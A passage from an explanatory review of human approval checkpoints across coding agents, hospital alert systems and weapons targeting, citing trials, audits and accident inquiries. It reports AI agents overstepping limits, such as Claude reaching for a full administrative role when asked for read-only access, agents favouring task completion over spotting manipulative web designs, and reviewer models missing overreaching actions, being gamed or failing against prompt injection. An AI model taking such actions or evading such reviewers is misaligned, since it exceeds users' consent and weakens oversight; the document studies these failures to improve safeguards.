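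The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 40%, compared with 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for those who had a model's help. The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

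Participants who wrote rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, so prompt fatigue does not explain their leniency. Stricter participants may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient ones to answer the prompts. This can't be the full explanation, because 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending. Those 31 still approved a $12 insurance policy more often (61%) than people who approved every action individually (35%) or had a model's help (50%). Writing rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

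Unrequested actions are also not always harmful. Nearly everyone in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which some users would welcome. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited more people for the rules condition alone. The trial therefore gives better evidence about what people do with an "ask" option than about how much protection they lose.

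People in both trials refused harmful or unrequested actions much more often than Anthropic's testers did, and even with the plainest display they refused 45% of them. One likely reason is that such actions made up about 40% to 70% of the requests people saw, depending on the trial and the group, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw only one among many ordinary prompts. People may look harder when they keep finding problems. The trials also differ in their participants and proposed actions, so they can't isolate this effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that habit may become the main danger when violations are rare.

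### Choosing when to ask, and making actions reversible

The timing of a check affects how much work an error wastes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, treats confirmation as a scheduling problem. It compares checkpoints within a task to a single check at the end, which it describes as the usual practice. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

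Checking an agent's work every few steps can waste less time than checking after every step or only at the end. Suppose a task has 12 steps of one minute each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. Each check takes half a minute, and all work from the first mistake to the next check is wasted. On average, the user loses 3.8 minutes to checks and wasted work with one check at the end, 6.6 minutes with a check after every step, and 2.9 minutes with a check after every fourth step. The calculation assumes that the user notices the mistake and can redo the work, so it does not apply to an email that has already been sent.

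Zhong and colleagues tried to make more actions fit that assumption. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them, and lets the agent undo its own mistakes in the meantime. It prompts the user beforehand only about access to particular files or folders, since reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 interactions with the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about as many tasks either way. In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted it in three, where the user could still have rejected the changes.

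A program answered the permission requests in these tests, so the results do not show that people review a batch of changes more carefully than a series of prompts. The final review is still an approval step, but it may work better than prompts because the user sees what happened to the files instead of having to guess a command's effects.

Watching an agent continuously also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked in the seller's favour. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and tended to put finishing the task first even when they did. Human supervisors helped them avoid more of it, but supervising took mental effort and narrowed people's attention, and people and agents together still fell for some designs. The study used models such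 as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones, so its findings about the supervisors will probably stay relevant longer than those about the agents.

### What a model fixes as the approver

A model reviewing requests does not get tired, even by the 720th. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A company can also improve the reviewer for every user at once. After Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewing model more information about the user's environment, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

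A reviewing model can also compare an action with the request behind it. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked the attempt. The reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't win approval through the persuasive writing that training on approval can encourage.

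Evidence from everyday use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users had to opt in to auto mode at the time, so the two groups of users may have differed in their work and their caution. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each mode.

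In a commissioned test of prompt injection, where attackers plant instructions in outside content to redirect the agent, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the reviewer is effective, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off. The models themselves were responsible for nearly all of the resistance.

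### What a model leaves open

The 89% catch rate applies to clearly dangerous commands. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a considerably higher miss rate, partly because auto mode did not check some file edits. The permission checkers in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* wrongly approved more than half of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

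A reviewing model is better placed to judge whether an action is harmful than whether the user consents to it. It can recognise that a command deletes a database, but only the user can say whether they want that, so the model has to infer consent from what the user has already said. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

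OpenAI's reviewer has similar limits. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent overreached, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee or as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts do not make people safe, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He asks for more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

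Training an agent on an automated reviewer's decisions would interrupt the approval feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose, but it could also reinforce any bad behavior the reviewer consistently misses. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer and stops a run after repeated denials. Neither company has published an experiment on whether training an agent on its reviewer's decisions makes the agent more careful or better at getting approval.

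People could still review the requests that the model flags. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and the model flags 89% of the harmful requests and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for the earlier version. About 18% of the flagged requests would then be harmful, compared with 0.1% of all requests. A person who saw only the flagged requests would have fewer decisions to make and more reason to read each one. But auto mode usually blocks a flagged request and tells the agent to find another route. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

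## Hospital records and trials of clinicians confirming or dismissing advice

Public records on coding agents show how people answer permission prompts but contain little evidence of what a system learns from the answers. Medicine has evidence on both. Hospitals have logged clinicians' responses to automated warnings for more than twenty years, and researchers have trained software on those logs to decide which warnings clinicians should see. Unlike an agent, this software only filters warnings and has no task of its own to finish, but it does learn from clinicians' responses at a checkpoint.

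Clinicians receive automated advice in two ways. In the older one, the system interrupts a clinician's order with a warning, as when a doctor prescribes a painkiller and an alert says that the patient is pregnant. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and proceed. In the newer one, the system proposes an action for the clinician to approve, as when a language model drafts a reply to a patient and a doctor decides whether to send it. Only the second is an approval gate, because in the first the person proposes the action and the software checks it. But in both, if the doctor clicks without paying attention, the action goes ahead without anyone having examined it.

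### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked the records to judge whether each override was appropriate.

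| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The most common reasons clinicians gave for overrides were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Each study used its own criteria for a good reason, which probably explains some of the very wide range in results for drug interactions. All five studies that looked for harm reported that inappropriate overrides led to more adverse drug events.

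A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because most overrides can be correct while clinicians still miss many of the warnings that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined a passive system, whose alerts do not interrupt the physician. Only 7.3% of its alerts were clinically appropriate, and physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Nearly two thirds of these inappropriate responses were to appropriate alerts, which implies that physicians mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts and only about 2% of the others.

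### Too many alerts, or too much of the same alert

Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after receiving many of them, has at least two possible explanations. Clinicians may receive more alerts than they can sort through, in which case a hospital should remove the uninformative ones. Or they may stop responding to any alert they have seen often enough, in which case retiring old alerts or changing how they look would help.

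Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records held nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months.

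These results favour the first explanation, though not decisively. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which an overload theory would not predict. The paper also cites an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Monthly averages could not show a decline within a single working day, like the one among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

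The drug alerts in these records had almost no effect on prescribing. The typical clinician's acceptance rate rounded to 0.0%. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, but still accepted only about 1%. A log like this contains little information about which alerts are useful, and some of the variation in it reflects who was answering.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they opened it to do something else. Some reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that measured only staff fatigue could mistake this for an improvement.

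### How a dismissal becomes a training label

One way to reduce the load is to hide alerts that clinicians would dismiss anyway. Predicting which ones those are takes little extra work because the log already contains millions of past responses. The procedure has five steps.

1. An alert appears, and the clinician accepts it or closes it.
2. The log stores the response along with facts known beforehand, such as the drug, the diagnosis and the department.
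3. Researchers label each alert "accepted" or "not accepted" and train a model to predict the label.
4. The model scores new alerts, and the software hides those that the clinician will probably not accept.
5. Hidden alerts produce no responses, so later training data covers only the alerts that the software still shows.

The third step discards the reason for the response. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, counted overriding, cancelling and taking no action all as "not accepted" when they prepared nearly three million alerts from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. An alert that a doctor read and overrode for a good reason got the same label as one closed unread. A model trained on such labels can predict quite accurately what clinicians will do. The fourth step then treats these predictions as judgements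 about which alerts are worth showing, which the model never learned to make.

Liu and colleagues extracted readable rules from their model describing when clinicians almost never accepted an alert, and had people check them. One suggested change was to turn off a pregnancy warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers on the postpartum ward, where patients have already given birth. Vanderbilt had already made that change. Another was to turn off a critical alert about suicidal thoughts for clinicians in one behavioural health department. The clinicians who reviewed this rule rejected it because a provider's department has no bearing on whether a patient needs a safety assessment, and they suggested retraining the staff instead.

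The statistics did not distinguish these two rules, because both met the requirement of covering alerts that clinicians failed to accept more than 98% of the time. Of the 1,727 rules that passed this and several other tests, the researchers confirmed 96 as helpful, either because the hospital had made a similar change itself or because clinicians agreed with the rule. Of the rest, 425 concerned alerts that Vanderbilt had since retired, so not all the unconfirmed rules were dangerous. Together the 96 rules would have removed 9.3% of alerts. An earlier filter from the same research group, which worked on medication alerts and had no human check on each rule, could have removed 54.1% while losing 0.9% of the alerts that clinicians accepted. The two figures describe different kinds of alert. The earlier filter's error rate also counts only accepted alerts, so removing a warning that a clinician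 wrongly ignored would count as a success.

### Two identical logs

The response log alone is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital shows clinicians 1,000 alerts a month about duplicate drugs, mostly during the day, and 1,000 about doses for patients with weak kidneys, mostly at the end of night shifts. Clinicians accept only alerts that warn of a real danger, but the tired night staff miss most of those.

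| | Duplicate drugs, daytime | Kidney doses, end of night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real dangers | 10 | 100 |
| Alerts accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts dismissed | 990 | 990 |
| Real dangers dismissed | 0 | 90 |

A model trained on clinicians' responses treats both kinds of alert alike because clinicians accept 1% of each. If it hides the duplicate-drug alerts, clinicians lose ten useful warnings and 990 useless ones, which could be worthwhile if they then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

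Hiding the kidney alerts also loses ten accepted warnings at first, because the night staff were already ignoring the other 90. The loss would grow if the hospital later changed its shifts. Rested staff who accepted 90% of the real warnings would catch 90 dangers a month, but with the alerts hidden they would catch none, and nothing in the log would indicate a problem.

The hospital could discover the difference with little work by having a pharmacist examine 50 dismissed alerts of each kind. She would expect to find no real dangers among the duplicate-drug alerts and four or five among the kidney alerts.

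### Filters that learn from each clinician

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, tested a filter of this kind at New York University's hospitals. It hid reminders about the shingles vaccine when the clinician seemed unlikely to respond. The researchers switched it on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It hid 43.67% of the reminders, and clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with it on and 331 with it off. That difference could easily be due to chance, but three weeks of each condition were too few to rule out a modest fall in orders.

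Chen and colleagues note that nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders. The alternating weeks partly made up for this, because clinicians saw every reminder when the filter was off. If a filter ran permanently, the hospital would lose that comparison unless it kept showing a random sample of the reminders the filter would otherwise hide.

The filter also learned from each clinician's history. Some clinicians had responded to none of their shingles reminders and others to 92%, and the model retrained every day on the latest responses. A clinician who ignored the reminder for a few weeks would probably see it less often. This does limited harm with a vaccine, since the patient can usually have it at a later visit, but the same design applied to drug-safety alerts would withhold the most warnings from clinicians who tend to ignore them.

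Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained a model to predict whether physicians at a teaching hospital in Taiwan would accept or reject an alert. They used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts, and the model's inputs included the physician's identity and department. They suggest that when the model predicts a rejection, the system should show no alert or only an unobtrusive one, and should send each physician a weekly email listing all their alerts. By the time the email arrives, the patient may have been taking the drug for several days. The model identified 87% of the alerts that physicians accepted, so it would have hidden or downgraded the other 13%. The paper reports predictions on past data, and the hospital had not put the model into practice.

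### Filters that learn from something else

A model can also learn from evidence other than the clinician's click. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, reviewed ten projects, several of which trained models to find prescribing errors instead of predicting responses. One of these, a commercial system called MedAware, ran alongside the existing alerts in an Israeli hospital department:

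| | Existing system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 prescriptions | 37.1 | 0.4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts that changed what the clinician did | 5.3% | 43% |

Physicians evidently respond more often when most of the alerts they see are relevant. But the comparison does not show how many real dangers MedAware missed, and a system that flags only one prescription in 250 could miss many. Graafsma and colleagues found that only two of the ten projects had been put into practice and that nobody had tested any of the models at a second hospital.

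Hospitals can also ask experts which alerts to keep. In a randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units, summarised by Graafsma and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues turned off all drug interaction alerts except those clinically relevant to intensive care. The number of high-risk drug combinations given to patients fell by 12%. This is better evidence than a lower override rate, which only measures how clinicians respond to alerts.

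Expert review also has weaknesses. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) found that several of the reasons for suppressing alerts were questionable on safety grounds. They suggested investigating gentler changes, such as rewording an alert, adapting it to the clinician's specialty, or showing it unobtrusively as long as someone is measuring the patient's blood levels and they stay within limits. With the last change, the alert's prominence would depend on the patient's condition instead of the doctor's habits.

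Another common redesign sorts alerts into tiers, so that only the most serious ones interrupt. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which ranking alerts by severity raised acceptance by 50%, even though the number of alerts rose by 60%. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more alerts mean less attention. Most of this evidence comes from single-hospital studies. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, so does most of the evidence on rules that make clinicians justify an override and on filters that learn from their responses.

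### AI Consult: training the clinicians

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, responded to ignored alerts by trying to change its clinicians' behavior. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during a visit. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem. For moderate concerns it shows a yellow bell, which the clinician may ignore. For serious concerns it opens a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

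Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to retract. In one early version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda also loosened the threshold for missing details in the patient's history, because acting on every such alert would have changed the clinicians' routine too much.

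Penda then randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the rest, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones those clinicians would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool ended only slightly fewer visits with an unresolved red alert than those who never saw the alerts. Penda examined the red alerts, found them generally sound, and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Colleagues coached one another, and each clinician received their "left in red" rate (the share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert) and its rank among their peers. The overall rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it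 stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. During this second period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only about 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had also made the software faster by the second period, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

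### Fewer mistakes or fewer red alerts

Clinicians changed their work in ways that triggered fewer warnings. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any category came back red fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group, so changes to the software cannot explain the fall. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes.

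However, the tool checks only what the clinician writes. A clinician can avoid a red alert by taking a better history or by writing a fuller account of the same history, much as a language model can learn what its grader scores highly. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Over the whole study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

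The physicians' ratings do not fully settle the question, because the physicians also saw only the notes. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in history-taking, where fuller notes would improve the ratings most. Language models' ratings of the visits showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians who had adapted their notes to one language model could get better ratings from another.

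Other results suggest that care itself improved. Clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medication less often, which longer notes can't easily explain. First alerts about treatment also became less common. Better care and longer notes are probably both part of the explanation. Follow-up calls did not help to separate the two. Of the patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

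Using the "left in red" rate as a target could lead clinicians to change good treatment plans just to clear the alerts. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert and in 34% of those that ended green, so about a third of the visits that ended red had no treatment error. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts were getting worse towards the end, so ranking clinicians against their peers evidently did not work for everyone.

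In three of the seven safety reports from the group with the tool, alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. In one of these cases, an infant died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

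The patients' behaviour would have been a poor substitute for the physicians' ratings, because patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%). A system trained to keep patients from going elsewhere could learn to recommend unnecessary drugs.

Penda and the designers of the learned filters both had records of dismissed alerts. The designers counted a dismissal as evidence against the alert, whereas Penda first checked whether the alert was right and then treated the dismissal as a reason to coach the clinician. GPT-4o did not learn from the clicks; the clinicians adapted, and staff rewrote the tool's instructions after complaints.

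### Signing drafted messages

Drafted replies to patients are more like the approval gates on coding agents, because the software proposes the action and a clinician must send it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. Claude Code users, by contrast, approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. This may be because a doctor can easily see what is wrong with a reply that will go out under their name.

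*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a trial covering 10,679 replies, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. They tended to keep the draft's pleasantries and change its substance. In other trials, many clinicians felt that drafts reduced their burden even where the measured time savings were inconsistent, so an organisation that asked its staff whether the tool saved time could get the wrong answer.

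Frequent editing is evidence that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous errors they catch. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors in drafts, much as Anthropic's trial planted commands, and count how many clinicians send them uncorrected. Many of the studies measure how much the clinician changed the draft. If a developer rewarded a model for drafts that clinicians changed less, the model could earn more reward by writing more accurate replies or by writing replies that busy doctors tend not to correct. A draft sent unchanged is as ambiguous as a dismissed alert, since the doctor may have found nothing wrong or may not have read it.

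## Accident reports and simulator studies of consent to use force

Militaries have had approval steps for weapons for decades, and some accident inquiries have recorded what the approvers knew when they gave approval. Unlike a doctor who doubts a drafted reply, a missile crew cannot always safely refuse or delay, because the crew may die if the threat is real.

### Rules on human judgment

The main US rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to management by consent. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select targets itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage, which is management by exception.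 The directive also allows for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises once they are active.

Even with a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator does not have to decide on each shot separately. The operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a single target group, but not every tank of a certain model.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term and says no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. An annotated edition by the think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the wording has not changed since 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clarifying it. US policy does not require a "human in the loop", though people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made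 this correction before the 2023 revision, which added no such requirement.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they target equipment and not people. The exemption is practical, because nobody could deliberate over each of thirty incoming rockets, but it means that the weapons whose operators have the least time to think don't get the most senior review. These weapons must still pass realistic tests, and their displays must clearly show operators which actions the system will perform by itself. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum rate for catching errors.

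In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also asked how the revision would guard against errors by software that only recommends targets.

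Such software may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. A House defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee's draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, spells out what human judgment involves. Operators would need to be able to supervise and stop the weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected its targets.

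Some of these gates exist only as rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that certain weapons can already act fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could remove such a gate without changing the weapon.

The newest international commitment is even vaguer. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An officer who approved a machine's targets without reading them would still be "involved". China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always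 under human control". Voice of America (November 2026) found no mention of the agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

### Consent without time to judge

Giving consent takes a second, but judging whether to give it usually requires information other than the machine's recommendation, and under time pressure people often have to decide without it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

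An example with invented numbers shows why the extra information matters. Suppose that one in a thousand objects on a crew's radar is a hostile missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. The software recognises 99% of the missiles but mistakes 1% of the aircraft for missiles. Out of 100,000 objects, it labels 99 missiles and 999 aircraft as missiles, so a missile label is right only 9% of the time.

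A crew that can call headquarters or get a radio identification may be able to tell missiles from friendly aircraft, but a crew that sees only the label has to treat every labelled object the same way. If it always fires, it shoots at ten friendly aircraft for every missile, and if it never fires, all the missiles get through. On these numbers, firing is better only if letting a missile through is more than ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The crew is unlikely to make that calculation because nobody has told it how often the label is wrong.

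### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, reports that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such missiles covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery queried the aircraft's electronic identification system and got no reply. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information about the wider air traffic.

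The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew members were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The person who consented to the shot got almost all their information from the system that had made the mistake.

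The second fatal shooting, in April, involved less consent. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's first autonomous-weapons directive, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). A Patriot unit detected what looked like a ballistic missile, but there was no missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order was in effect an approval to fire, although the officer did not know it. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

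The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control over major actions. It also noted that, with 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare failure was therefore likely to happen.

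People can also misjudge a target when the machine's data are correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's equipment had recorded the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The investigators thought that stress and fixation on the expected threat had probably distorted how the crew read the data. Giving people more control would not have prevented this error unless they also had time, or someone whose job was to question the first interpretation.

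### Twenty seconds per target

The journalist Yuval Abraham's article *'Lavender'* (*+972 Magazine*, April 2024) describes Israel's use of AI in Gaza, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to Abraham, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence each time. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One told the *Guardian* that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

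The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the *Guardian* published. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently check that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

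The two accounts conflict on what Lavender does but only partly on the review, since an army can require an independent check that some of its officers barely carry out. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its review records. Nobody has published the share of errors that reviewers caught. If the reported 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the list in just over 200 hours.

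If Abraham's account is accurate, the army weakened the check before individual officers did. It used a sample's 90% accuracy as the reason to stop examining each case. The review was meant to find which names on the list were wrong, and officers could not learn that from an overall error rate.

### Experiments on approving targets

Accident reports can't be used to estimate how often people approve wrong targets, because nobody holds an inquiry when an approver catches the mistake. Experiments can measure this more directly, though few use real operators. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study come closest in expertise, and they often accepted flawed proposals when short of time. They weren't deciding whether to attack anyone, but like the Patriot crew, they had little information about what the system was doing.

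*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007) studied people supervising four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, with a different level of automation for each group. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves when the rules allowed it, unless the operator objected. Operators in that group showed evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. When the workload was low, operators' strategies worked fairly well at every level of automation, which suggests that the risk depends on how busy the approver is as well as on whether the system waits for approval.

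Cummings had earlier applied this idea to the Patriot in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), writing that operators had ten seconds to veto the system's decision. The British inquiry put the time available in the Tornado case at about a minute. Both are short for a decision that depends on checking with a second source.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Respondents judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could then change their answer after receiving a suggestion, which came from a human analyst for some and from an AI system for others. Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know who would defer to the AI when they should have kept their own answer.

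Respondents' reliance on the AI's advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the advice, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, respondents' confidence in themselves, and whether the human or AI adviser was described as highly competent. A short course that teaches operators a little about AI could therefore make them worse approvers than no course would. The survey did not test such a course, and its respondents were not protecting comrades or making decisions that put lives at risk.

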